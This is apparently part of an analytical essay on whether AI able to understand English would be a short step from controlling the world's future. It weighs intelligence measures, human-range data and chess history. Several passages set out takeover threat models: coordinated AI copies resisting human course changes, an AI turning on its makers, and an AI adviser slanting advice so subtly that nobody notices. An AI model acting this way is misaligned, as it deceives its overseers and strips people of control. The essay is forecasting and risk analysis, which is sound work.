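Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is also biased unless one restricts the choice of computer, because the length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it.

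Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) call Legg and Hutter's idea the "optimization power" concept of intelligence, a name that invites confusion with Yudkowsky's measure. The two measures can give opposite results. The village idiot with the password has great optimisation power but little universal intelligence, while a brilliant program on an isolated computer could have the reverse.

A high universal score doesn't even guarantee competence on Earth, because an agent could fail at everything people care about and hardly lower its score. An environment that takes 100 bits more to describe than noughts and crosses has 2¹⁰⁰ times less weight, and a world with eight billion people presumably takes many more bits than that.

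Legg and Hutter also deliberately separate intelligence from success. In one example, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player gets the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. After twelve rounds any sensible player has learned to say yes, but in the thirteenth the questioner shoots anyone who does. The sensible player dies, even though his answer was the more intelligent one given what he knew. A dim player who never noticed the pattern may say no and live. Control, unlike intelligence, depends on what actually happens, even when an agent loses because of a fact it couldn't have known.

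### An advantage over rivals

Neither measure requires the agent to have rivals, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" is mainly about them. It means having enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination. As the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, whether an agent has such an advantage depends on its circumstances, because a technology that would have let somebody dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

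An agent can therefore lose its advantage without losing any ability. An AI with a five-year lead over anything comparable might be able to dominate, while the same AI with a five-week lead might be one competitor among several. An unintelligent agent could also hold a decisive advantage if it had inherited the right weapons. No test score can establish that an AI has such an advantage, because the score contains no information about other agents.

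The holder of an advantage may also fail to use it. For four years after 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, though historians can dispute whether so few would have been decisive. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes a post-war plan that would have secured American dominance for a generation. The plan collapsed when Stalin realised that the American side could easily outvote his on the Security Council. Bostrom argues there that many of the things that stop people from exploiting such an advantage wouldn't stop an artificial system. For example, people hesitate to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it.

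Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain. Either a world government or a machine could fill this role.

### From a task to the world's future

It is easier to judge the distance to control by looking at jobs of increasing scale than by estimating bits.

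| Job | Time span | Other agents | Resistance | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a task, such as repairing a program | Minutes to weeks | Few or none | Usually none | Try again |
| Running a business | Years | Staff, suppliers, customers | Competitors | Lose money, perhaps start another |
| Winning an election | Months to years | Up to millions of voters | Rivals who win only if the candidate loses | Wait for the next election |
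| Directing a state | Years to decades | Officials, soldiers, the public, other states | Opposition parties, courts, rebels, foreign powers | Some wars and collapses are permanent |
| Determining the world's future | No end date | Everyone | States and other groups organised to prevent it | Probably no second attempt |

The time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete, mostly measures progress at the first of these jobs. Longer tasks require more patience and better planning, but running a business also involves people with aims of their own. Employees quit, customers find something cheaper, and competitors copy whatever works, so a plan that was good in January may be useless by June. A manager has to keep revising the plan, usually without knowing for months whether the last revision helped.

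An election adds rivals who are working to defeat the candidate, and a fixed date after which no plan can help. The winner gets an office but still has to bring about the outcomes he or she campaigned for.

Directing a state means getting those outcomes through many people who could refuse. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate and the government gives him a lot of authority. Power can therefore increase suddenly. A new president gains control of a civil service and an army on the first day, which no amount of business skill would have provided. An AI cannot legally hold the office, so it would have to work through people who can, or do without that authority.

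At the highest level of control, the agent has to overcome the states themselves, which are likely to combine against it if they notice in time. It must also stay in control. The EA Forum entry suggests that domination may require being able to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones, whereas a president needs to hold power only until the next election.

The order of the jobs helps show what the small-step claim is about, though it isn't strictly an order of difficulty, since a hereditary king can direct a state even if he could never have won an election or run a shop. Large-scale control begins with directing a state, because a state governs a whole society. About two hundred people do that job today with ordinary human minds, so someone who starts from the right position doesn't need more than human intelligence to do it. The 2010 sentence was about the last job in the table,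 controlling the Earth's destiny, which nobody has ever done. We therefore have no human example to show how much intelligence that job takes, or whether intelligence is the main requirement.

### One system or many copies

People can copy software, so "an AI" may mean one running program or a million of them. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) treats individual and collective takeoffs as different routes to power. In an individual takeoff, a single AI pulls ahead, perhaps by improving itself or by running on much more hardware. Control can also pass to AIs as a group. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes AIs making up a growing part of the economy, which gives people more reason to develop them and hand them control. This shift could start gradually and still end in a sudden change if one of those AIs later found a way to make itself far more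 powerful.

A million copies that share a goal and coordinate their work amount to one agent, much as an army does. Even if each copy is no better than a competent employee, the group might still be able to direct a state. Premise 4 is that intelligence modestly above the human level is enough for large-scale control, so we need to specify whether this is the intelligence of each copy or of the whole organisation.

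A million AIs working for different owners are a different case. Together they might run most of the economy, and people might have become unable to do without them. But if no AI or group of AIs chose where the economy was going, humans would have lost control without any AI having gained it. One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask what would happen if people tried to change course. Coordinated copies would act together to stop them. The separate AIs might also make a change very difficult, but only as a side effect of each doing its own work.

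### Large effects without control

A person who releases a deadly pathogen may change the world more than any president, but he controls only whether to release it. Once it is spreading, he can't choose who dies, which governments fall or what the survivors build. If he wants a different outcome a month later, he can't bring it about.

Optimisation power is a poor measure of control in this case. Suppose all he wanted was a pandemic that killed millions, and there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of one that year anyway. By causing it he scores about 10 bits, as much as the agent that won over the committee. He scores this high because he got what he wanted, but he could have brought about hardly any other large outcome. Large-scale control requires a choice among many such outcomes, including ones that need people to stay alive and cooperate, and the ability to correct events when they go off course.

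He comes closer to control if he only threatens to release the pathogen. Governments that believe him and can't find him may give in to one demand after another, and while they do, he is steering what happens. But his position is fragile, because it ends when the police find him or someone develops a vaccine. Carrying out the threat would also lose him most of his leverage.

Sotala introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for a level of capability sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, whether or not its holder could dominate the world. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), he gives the example of an AI that acts too early to take over but still kills hundreds of millions of people. He adds that an AI that turns on its makers might not be trying to take over the world, but only to gain more freedom to act and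 to defend itself against other AIs. Destroying a society takes much less capability than directing one, so someone can believe that AI is still far from controlling large-scale outcomes and also expect it to become catastrophically dangerous soon.

Advisers are harder to classify. Suppose a president follows an AI's recommendations on everything. If the AI only gives its best answer to each question, it has enormous effects but isn't pursuing a goal of its own. If it slants its advice to move the country towards its own goal, it is directing the state for as long as the president keeps listening. Large-scale control requires success against opposition, so the AI has that control only if it could keep its influence after people noticed and objected. An AI that slanted its advice subtly enough might never face opposition, because nobody would notice.

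## The argument from differences between human minds

The commenter who in 2010 called Einstein only modestly smarter than Bush was using a scale from Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), which describes two versions of a graph from his lectures. The first shows intelligence as it appears in everyday life, with the village idiot at one end of a line and Einstein at the other. The second, which Yudkowsky prefers, places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end of a line that continues far to the right, towards minds that nobody has built.

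Premise 2, that human minds differ little from one another compared with the range of possible minds, states what this second graph shows. It matters to the small-step claim because a machine that reaches the bottom of a narrow human range should soon pass the top. If the human range is wide, an AI could spend decades inside it, understanding English about as well as an ordinary person and no more able than that person to take over the world.

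### Similar brains

Yudkowsky puts the village idiot next to Einstein on his graph of intelligence because they have the same kind of brain. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he compares any genetic differences between them to engine tweaks. He thinks a chimpanzee's brain differs from the village idiot's far more than Einstein's does. When Hofstadter saw the graph at a conference in 2006, he said that Einstein should be way off on the right. Yudkowsky attributed this to a cultural gap, since he had known about the idea of a planet-sized computer since he was twelve. He concedes that arguing from fictional minds is a fallacy.

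He also has a better reason for leaving so much room above Einstein. People evolved to hunt and to deal with one another, and they need all their concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. A mind better suited to physics could presumably go much further in it than ours have. But this concerns only the part of the line to Einstein's right, so someone could accept it and still think that the village idiot belongs far to Einstein's left.

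In a companion essay, *Einstein's Superpowers*, Yudkowsky tries to explain why Einstein looks so exceptional. He suspects that a fair number of people have had comparable minds but achieved little because they chose an unimportant problem, attacked it from the wrong angle, gave up, or finished second. If so, the gap in achievement exaggerates the gap in intelligence. One reader replied that Einstein may have been intelligent enough to choose the right problem and to see the value of persisting. The disagreement matters a lot for AI, because persistence should be easy for a machine, which needs no salary and doesn't get bored, while good judgement about problems may be hard to achieve. Harth counts judging a research direction among the harder kinds of reasoning.

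Bostrom used the same scale in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought that building a machine as smart as a village idiot would almost certainly take longer than improving it until it was much smarter than any human.

### The chimpanzee's brain and ours

The other support for the scale comes from evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago, and animals have had brains for more than 500 million years, so the differences between our brains and theirs evolved in the last 1% or so of that time. The most obvious difference is size. The blogger Scott Alexander (2017), in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, gives brain volumes of 275 to 500 cubic centimetres for chimpanzees and 1,050 to 1,500 for a sample of 46 men. A new kind of brain probably could not have evolved so quickly, so ours must mostly be an enlarged and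 adjusted version of the old one. Yet these changes gave humans enough power to decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. Engineers with a chimpanzee-level machine might likewise need to add little to reach our level, and little more to pass it.

According to the evolutionary argument, a small change in the brain can make a huge difference to what its owner can do. This conflicts with Yudkowsky's inference that Einstein and the village idiot must be close in intelligence because their brains are so alike. If small changes can have huge effects, similar brains don't show that two people have similar abilities. One early reader of the essay pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, which makes the anatomical evidence look weaker still.

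A defender can avoid this objection by dropping the claim about ability. They could grant that Einstein may have been vastly more capable than the village idiot, but argue that the difference took little design work, so engineers could cross it quickly. Bostrom's forecast depends on this version of the argument.

### From similar brains to quick progress

*The range of human intelligence*, from AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI develops, distinguishes distance in performance from distance in development effort, which are easy to confuse. Performance is how well somebody does at mental tasks, and development effort is how difficult it would be to build a machine that does equally well. Premise 2 supports a forecast only if we can infer from the similarity of human brains that going from a mediocre human level to the best would take little development effort.

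AI Impacts doubts that differences between human minds show the step is small. Anyone can make a machine worse by breaking a random part, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design, or that adding a random part would make it better. Every generation is born with new harmful mutations, which natural selection removes only gradually, so we should expect people to vary in intelligence even if improving on the best human brain were extremely difficult. In the most extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain has much the same architecture as a living person's, but building an AI only as capable as a brain-dead person would not mean that human-level AI was close.

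The mutation theory may not be the main explanation of why people differ. Geneticists have found that intelligence, like height, depends on very many common genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. But AI Impacts' argument doesn't need the theory to be complete. Whatever makes one brain work better than another could be easy or very hard for engineers to supply, and we can't tell which from the similarity of the brains.

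Small differences in ability can also multiply into large differences in output. The physicist William Shockley studied the output of researchers in 1957 and suggested that publishing a paper takes about eight abilities, such as finding a good problem, recognising a result and writing it up. Someone 50% better at each of the eight would produce 1.5⁸, or about 25 times, as much. No single ability explains such a gap, and a developer would have to improve all eight to close it.

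The objection I find hardest to answer is that we have no reason to expect AI to improve along the line from the village idiot to Einstein.

A machine at the village idiot's level won't have a village idiot's brain, so the tweaks that separate the two men's brains may have no counterpart in the machine. Strong and weak language models do resemble each other, since most use the same kind of network and similar training, and this suggests that small design differences matter in machines too. But companies have spent years and many billions of dollars getting from the weak models to the strong ones, so moving between similar designs can still take great effort.

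### How far apart people are

The width of the human range depends heavily on what one measures. In *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), the psychologist David Wechsler compared people near the top and bottom of the population on many physical and mental traits. He found that the best rarely exceeded the worst by more than about three to one, which looks like good support for the narrow view.

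Measures of output give a much wider range. AI Impacts cites Shockley's finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. Some people claim that programmers also differ by a factor of ten, but others dispute this. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. These groups include only people who were good enough to enter the field, so the whole population presumably varies more.

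These findings are compatible because modest differences in several capacities can multiply into large differences in output, as in Shockley's explanation. Output also depends on training, determination and luck, as Yudkowsky argued about Einstein. Finally, a ratio means little without a natural unit. For example, the best Putnam entrant was not infinitely more intelligent than those who scored zero.

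### How long AI took to cross the range

The time AI takes to go from a low human level to the top is more relevant to forecasting than any comparison between people. AI Impacts estimated this time for several tasks by choosing one mark for beginners and another for the best people, then looking for the year in which a program first passed each mark. Progress from the first mark to the second took decades in chess, which the next section covers, and in most of the other games.

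| Task | From first attempt to beginner level | AI passed beginners | AI reached the top human level | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts | About 4 years, under 10 | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Under 19 years | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | About none | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 |
| Recognising images | Over 14 years | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The dates vary in quality. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* relies mostly on Wikipedia, and estimates that the crossing took at least 33 years. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) had to make informed guesses about the early programs, which had no ratings because they didn't play in human tournaments. The end date for Go is firmer. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and by October a new version was winning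 89 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten him.

StarCraft is a video game of war and economic planning. Korzekwa (2020) dates beginner-level play by programs to the year of the game's release, based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The standard for top human play is also lower than in Go, since the professional whom DeepMind's AlphaStar beat in 2018 seems to have ranked about thirteenth on that year's circuit. How well AlphaStar compares with people also depends on whether it is allowed to give commands faster than a human hand could.

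AI crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses a contest in which a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. To estimate a beginner's level, the researchers had five friends try it, and their median score was 81%. The winning program of 2012 got 84.7% right. A person who had practised on hundreds of images and learned many of the categories got 94.9% right, and a program beat that in 2015 with about 95.5%. Five friends and one expert are a small sample, and a more talented expert might have stayed ahead of the programs for longer.

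If Yudkowsky's scale describes AI progress, programs should take a long time to reach the bottom of the human range and then cross it quickly. Image recognition fits this pattern, but draughts and StarCraft contradict it. Draughts programs took several times as long to cross the range as to reach it, and StarCraft programs reached beginner level almost immediately. Two other cases are less clear. IBM's Watson took two or three years to go from the level of weaker champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* to beating the best, but that covers only the top of the range. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (2018), programs for diagnosing this eye disease started just below expert level and still took about ten years to reach it.

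A defender of the narrow range can fairly object that the games compare people with very different amounts of training. A beginner at Go differs from a champion mainly in having played very little, whereas the village idiot and Einstein are supposed to differ in their brains. Among people who had all trained hard for years, the range would be narrower and AI would have crossed it faster. But the small-step claim is about AI getting from ordinary to exceptional competence, so it would also have to hold for the part of that distance that people cover by training.

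How quickly AI crosses the range of human ability also depends on when one starts counting. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, went from random moves to superhuman Go and chess in hours by playing against itself. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* doesn't accept this as evidence of a fast crossing, because the first programs to play as well as a weak human had come decades earlier. It does allow that the leap might be relevant to forecasts about more general systems. Researchers spent decades learning how to build AlphaZero, and a single training run then took it through the whole human range. If a general AI crossed the human range in a single training run, people would have hardly any time to react, even if earlier systems had been progressing through that range for a very long time.

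### Why the range might be wide

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, and had written a guide to superintelligence that used Go as an example of a sudden rise. AI Impacts' figures changed his mind about the facts, but he was puzzled that programs take so long to get from the level of an average person to Einstein's, when a mouse seems immeasurably further from the average person than the average person is from Einstein. He thought the mutation theory explained why people differ, but not why the differences are so large compared with people's distance from a mouse.

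His second explanation is that human brains use the wrong equipment for many of these tasks. He imagines a child whose powerful computer will run only the game *Minecraft*. She needs a calculator, so she builds one from blocks inside the game, and it manages only a few operations a second however fast the computer is. Perhaps ordinary people play board games in a similarly roundabout way, using almost none of the brain's real power, while experts have found a way to use more of it. Beginners would then play about as badly as anyone can, and the human range would cover nearly everything from terrible to excellent. This fits the table fairly well, because AI crossed the human range fastest in recognising objects, which brains evolved to do. Alexander's counterexample was driving, which also suits our eyes and reflexes, yet self-driving cars in 2017 seemed stuck between the worst human drivers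 and the best.

Another possibility is that AI performs at a human level only on average, because it is far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. Alexander thought this was true of driving and chess, but he found it surprising that the average should fall within the human range so often.

The explanation he found most satisfying was that the range of human intelligence really is enormous. He invented a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score and kept improving at the same rate, it would need another 45 years to reach Einstein's, including more than 37 to get from the village idiot to Einstein.

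The biological evidence for this is weak. Alexander suggests that the largest and smallest brains in his sample of men differ by about as much as the smallest differs from a chimpanzee's, but on his own figures the first difference is 450 cubic centimetres and the second is between 550 and 775. Brain size is also only a rough guide to intelligence. He also tries the encephalisation quotient, which compares brain size with body size and is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger than the gap between mice and chimpanzees if we subtract these values but smaller if we divide them, and the values give us no reason to prefer either method.

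Alexander points out that a wide human range is only partly reassuring. AI improving at a steady rate would take a long time to pass through the human levels of planning or political skill. But a wide range would also mean that evolution raised intelligence by a huge amount in a few million years, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design works. He compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but which engineers could then make bigger by adding more hydrogen. So the same evidence supports a slow crossing if progress is steady and a fast one if developers find a design they can simply enlarge.

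### The knowledge outside any one brain

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich disputes the evolutionary argument's premise that better brains gave humans their power over nature. He describes European explorers who starved in places where local people had lived comfortably for generations. The explorers had equally good brains but didn't know which plants were safe or how to prepare them, and couldn't work it out in time. Henrich also draws on experiments in which small children did little better than apes at puzzles about space and quantity, but far better at learning from a demonstration. On his account, people became powerful because each generation copied what earlier ones had discovered and added a little to it.

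The economist Robin Hanson made a related argument about AI in a late 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He thought that economic growth came from many people and firms developing and sharing small improvements, and he doubted that one machine with a clever design could outgrow all of them combined. If Henrich and Hanson are right, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is poor evidence that a slightly better mind gets a lot more power. A human who grew up alone in a forest would have a bigger brain than the chimpanzees there but might not live as well.

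The usual reply is that an AI can inherit the knowledge by reading. Language models have taken in much of it this way, each learning from far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. Copies of a model also start with everything the original learned, whereas every child has to begin again. An AI therefore wouldn't be in the position of the starving explorers, at least where somebody had written the local knowledge down.

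I don't think

 this settles the matter, because reading brings an AI only up to what people already know, and its rivals have the same libraries. To gain power over everyone else it would have to discover things that they haven't, and Hanson's claim is that discovery is slow and takes many hands. Much practical knowledge has also never reached the page, such as what experienced staff in a chip factory do when a machine drifts out of adjustment. On the other hand, a large number of AI copies could do the discovering together and share each result at once. That would be cultural accumulation of Henrich's kind at a much higher speed. The objection therefore weakens the case for a single brilliant machine more than the case for many cooperating ones.

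### Where language models belong on the scale

It is hard to say what a language model's position on the line from mouse to Einstein would mean. In *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, Expertium (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and got 401. The same model could write computer code and text in dozens of languages, yet it needed hundreds of hours and a lot of help to get through a *Pokémon* game. No human has that combination of abilities, and Expertium doubts that any upbringing could produce it. Expertium concludes that people and AI don't belong on the same one-dimensional scale.

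The examples are now out of date. One commenter gave the 269-word task to OpenAI's o3, which got it right, and argued that surprising failures had become steadily harder to find. Expertium replied that the task was never meant to be especially hard, and that the surprise was that a model could match experts at one task and be useless at a closely related one. Another commenter noted that the word-counting example is also a little unfair, because language models handle text in chunks that don't correspond to words. For comparison, that commenter suggested asking a person to speak, without counting, until they had used 269 words beginning with T.

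Others defended the graph as a picture of the general direction. The commenter who had tested o3 accepted that a single line was little use for describing current models, but expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years. If that happened, the unevenness would hardly matter on a graph covering centuries. Expertium thought a single dimension would describe the trend poorly even then. A third commenter asked how long it would be before AI was vastly better than human experts at one task and "merely far above them" at another.

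The unevenness is a bigger problem for the small-step claim than that exchange suggests. Premise 2 is about what happens after a machine reaches the bottom of the human range, but an uneven machine doesn't reach it at any one time. It passes the best people at some tasks years before it matches ordinary people at others. How soon it could take control then depends on when it catches up at the tasks that matter for control, even if its average ability is high.

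Some defenders of the narrow range think that language models are the wrong test of it. These models learn from text by people of every level of ability, so training quickly brings them to roughly an ordinary writer's level, and going further takes different data and much new research. A machine that learned more as people do might still go through the whole range at once. If so, language models' progress should have slowed when they reached the ordinary level, but METR's time horizons show no such slowdown. A different defence is that the models make up for mediocre intelligence with vast knowledge, so their scores rise gradually while their underlying intelligence hardly changes. In support of this, people learn many things from far fewer examples than a model needs. But this defence requires a measure of intelligence that excludes knowledge, and nobody has agreed on one.

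Yudkowsky has conceded part of the argument. In 2025 he said he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He added that AI had arguably reached the lower level only in 2024, with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, and that the time involved was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. Several years is much longer than the days or weeks that some people had taken the graph to imply, but much shorter than the decades that Go and draughts took.

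## The argument from computer chess

Chess, which has a long record and a numerical scale of skill, is the usual evidence for premise 3, that machine progress does not stop at the human level. The 2010 commenter also cited chess, arguing that anyone in 1950 who expected computers to play legal chess but never beat grandmasters would have been proved wrong within a few decades.

Optimists about computer chess made mistakes too, so its history is a reason to distrust short timetables as well as disbelief. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet.

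One participant in the 2010 discussion objected that a few decades earlier, the same people would have agreed that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than playing good chess, which is almost certainly false. Defenders replied that understanding language requires a much deeper model of the world than playing chess does. One of them thought a fairer comparison would be a machine that could learn any board game to expert level without being given the rules. DeepMind's MuZero roughly did this in 2019 for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and nobody thinks it came close to controlling the Earth. Understanding English is a more demanding milestone than playing chess or learning board games, but people also believed that good chess required general intelligence until a machine without general intelligence played it well.

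### From legal moves to world champion

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* dates the first published program that could play a full game to 1951. Alan Turing wrote it, and he had to work out its moves by hand because he had no computer able to run it. Later in the decade, Alex Bernstein and his colleagues at IBM ran a complete program on a computer.

| Year | Program | What it did | Approximate rating |
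|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | Bernstein's program | Played complete games, badly | None |
| 1967 | Mac Hack | Entered tournaments against people | 1,530 |
| 1983 | Belle | Earned the American master title | Over 2,200 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | Beat a grandmaster, Bent Larsen, in a tournament | 2,550 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ | About Kasparov's level |
| 2021 | Stockfish 14 | Led a rating list of chess engines | 3,745 |

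The ratings come from different lists, so they are only roughly comparable. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman gave the figure for Mac Hack in the 2021 forum thread *How many of you believe that Stockfish 12 or Komodo can give...*. He played the program in 1967 without his queen and got about even results.

Chess programs took about 40 years to go from legal play to world champion. The interval is 30 years if we start from Mac Hack, a competent amateur, and nine if we start from Deep Thought's win over Larsen. The 2010 comment starts from legal play, which is a strange counterpart to understanding English, since a program can play legally by picking its moves at random. According to premise 1, a machine that fully understands English already has near-human general intelligence, so it is more like Mac Hack or even Deep Thought. Starting from either of those programs would support the small-step claim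 better, because the interval is shorter.

Chess programs kept improving after 1997. Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, drew a match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002 and lost one to a later version in 2006. Since then the best engines have gained hundreds of rating points, and top players use them to check their games.

Computers took longer to reach the top level in Go than in chess, but they covered the last stage faster. Albert Zobrist wrote the first complete Go program in 1968, and for decades even the best programs lost to ordinary club players. In 2006 programmers began using a method that judges a move by playing out many partly random games from the position it leads to. Two years later the program MoGo beat a professional who gave it a huge handicap of nine stones. AlphaGo beat a professional, Fan Hui, on even terms in October 2015. Five months later, nearly half a century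 after Zobrist's program, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world.

### How soon is "very soon"?

In a 2025 introductory essay on the dangers of AI, MIRI made a stronger version of the chess argument. It claimed that AI vastly outstrips every human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, "or very soon afterwards". A critic replied that this was false of chess, Go, mathematics, essay writing, programming and recognising a dog in a photograph, unless "very soon" can mean ten years. The claim holds for Go if being able to play at all means beating one of the top thousand professionals, but that sets the bar unusually high.

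A defender agreed that the passage was hyperbolic. The defender estimated that chess programs were comparable with humans by the mid-1960s and took about 40 years to become far better, while Go programs could play "at all" in 2009 and took about eight years to become far better. But the defender thought that people who hire or buy machines experience the change differently. Someone who needs work of professional quality has no use for a program that falls short of it, but switches as soon as one meets the standard, because it is also cheaper and faster than a person and never gets tired. The machine therefore seems to arrive suddenly, even if it had been improving for decades.

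The defender therefore suggested the weaker claim that once AI is at all competitive with professionals at a narrow task, people usually become unable to compete within a handful of years. This fits Go very well but not chess, where a program was already beating a grandmaster in 1988 and the world champion could still draw a match in 2002. The defender called chess a weird outlier, because simple search works on it but early computers were too slow to search far. That may be right, but then chess is a poor example for anyone arguing that the step from understanding to control will be quick.

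The critic cared about the wording because a few years between AIs about as good as people and vastly better ones could matter a great deal. In that time, people could study the earlier AIs, use them for safety research, and see more clearly what is coming. The defender asked whether a three-year window would change the conclusion, and the critic thought it would make a takeover about a third as likely. Bensinger assumed in the 2013 argument that the interval between the two kinds of AI would be very short.

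### What a chess rating measures

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, designed the rating system to predict results. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. The expected score is 0.5 when d is 0, 1/(1 + 0.1) or about 0.91 when d is 400, and 1/(1 + 0.01) or about 0.99 when d is 800. Each extra 400 rating points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten.

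A rating therefore describes only a player's chances against other players. The scale has no natural zero, so we can't say that an engine rated 3,600 is twice as good at chess as a person rated 1,800. Equal gains in rating can also differ in difficulty. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, one of Belle's two creators, had versions of it play one another, each looking a different number of moves ahead. An extra level of search added about 250 points among the weaker versions, but less above a rating of about 2,000.

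Later engines show the same pattern over a much wider range. Houdini 3, an engine from 2013, gained about 300 points when it could examine 4,000 positions per move instead of 2,000, but only 79 when it went from about 2 million to 4 million. At that level, gaining another 300 points would have taken at least four doublings of computing. Ratings can therefore rise steadily over time even when each gain takes far more computing than the last.

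Part of the slowdown comes from the game itself. Most strong players think that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw in chess, as it does in noughts and crosses. Top engines already draw most of their games with one another from the normal starting position. So there is probably a limit to how well chess can be played, but it is well above the level of the best human players.

### The man in the top tier

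Yudkowsky wrote a story about people who can't imagine that ceiling being above them. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (Yudkowsky, 2025), a Mr Humman is one of the better players in a small-town chess club. He believes that everyone who has learned the important ideas in chess belongs to a "top tier", and that nobody in it can be truly better than anyone else. When an International Master visits the town, Humman gives himself a 40% chance of beating him. A young woman called Tessa looks up what this implies. An International Master has a rating of at least 2,400, so Humman would need to be rated about 2,330. (With d = −70, the formula does give 0.40.)

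The master beats Humman while playing two other people and editing an essay. Humman concedes that the master is faster, because he can see that advantage, but he can't imagine what a better move would look like. He suggests that the two of them play as a team to cover each other's weaknesses. Later he reasons the same way about AI, arguing that humans are in the top tier of minds because they have language and abstract thought, so nothing can be much smarter. Tessa answers that a human brain has to fit through its mother's hips at birth and run on about 20 watts, so it would be strange if the limits of intelligence were at the human level.

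Humman also objects to ratings, since players have different strengths and a single number can't describe them. Tessa grants the differences but says ratings work because results are mostly transitive: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will probably beat C. One reader thought she had dismissed Humman too quickly, because a move might be good against cautious players and bad against aggressive ones, so that styles beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The same reader cited DeepMind research which suggests that such circles exist in real games but matter less as play approaches perfection. If so, Humman is wrong to think they matter most in the top tier. Another reader pointed out that Humman himself played far below that level.

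The story is persuasive about chess because the ratings independently show that chess can be played much better than the best humans play it. Its argument about intelligence in general rests mostly on the physical limits of the brain. That is enough to make Humman's view implausible, but several readers complained that hardly any informed critic of Yudkowsky holds it. Critics more often dispute how fast AI will improve and what a much smarter machine could do, and someone can agree with everything Tessa says and still disagree with Yudkowsky on both.

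### Faster machines and better programs

Computing power grew enormously over the forty years of chess progress. Bernstein's program examined about 2,800 positions in eight minutes, or roughly six a second. Deep Blue examined around 200 million a second, over 30 million times as many. Programmers spent much of that period waiting for faster chips, so the difficulty of chess doesn't explain all of its length.

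A researcher who posts as hippke tried to separate the effects of hardware and software by estimating how well a modern engine would play on old hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang* (hippke, 2020) concludes that Stockfish would play at Kasparov's level on a 486, a home computer chip from 1994. With better software, a home computer could have matched Kasparov three years before IBM's supercomputer beat him. Hippke estimated that modern algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of 100, equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress.

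He got this result without an actual 486. In a more careful version of the experiment the following year, he had Stockfish 8 play a copy of itself that had half as much thinking time, and measured how many rating points the slower copy lost. He kept halving the time until the engine was examining as few positions as it could have on an old chip. The first halving lowered the rating by only 14 points, but the last few each lowered it by far more. Stockfish 8, which rated about 3,400 on a modern machine, would still have rated about 3,000 on a good home computer from 1997.

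The opposite experiment, running an old engine on new hardware, was harder. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) matched Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against a current version of Stockfish, and Rebel lost all 1,000 games. This shows that Rebel is much weaker but not how much weaker, because any sufficiently large gap in strength could produce the same score.

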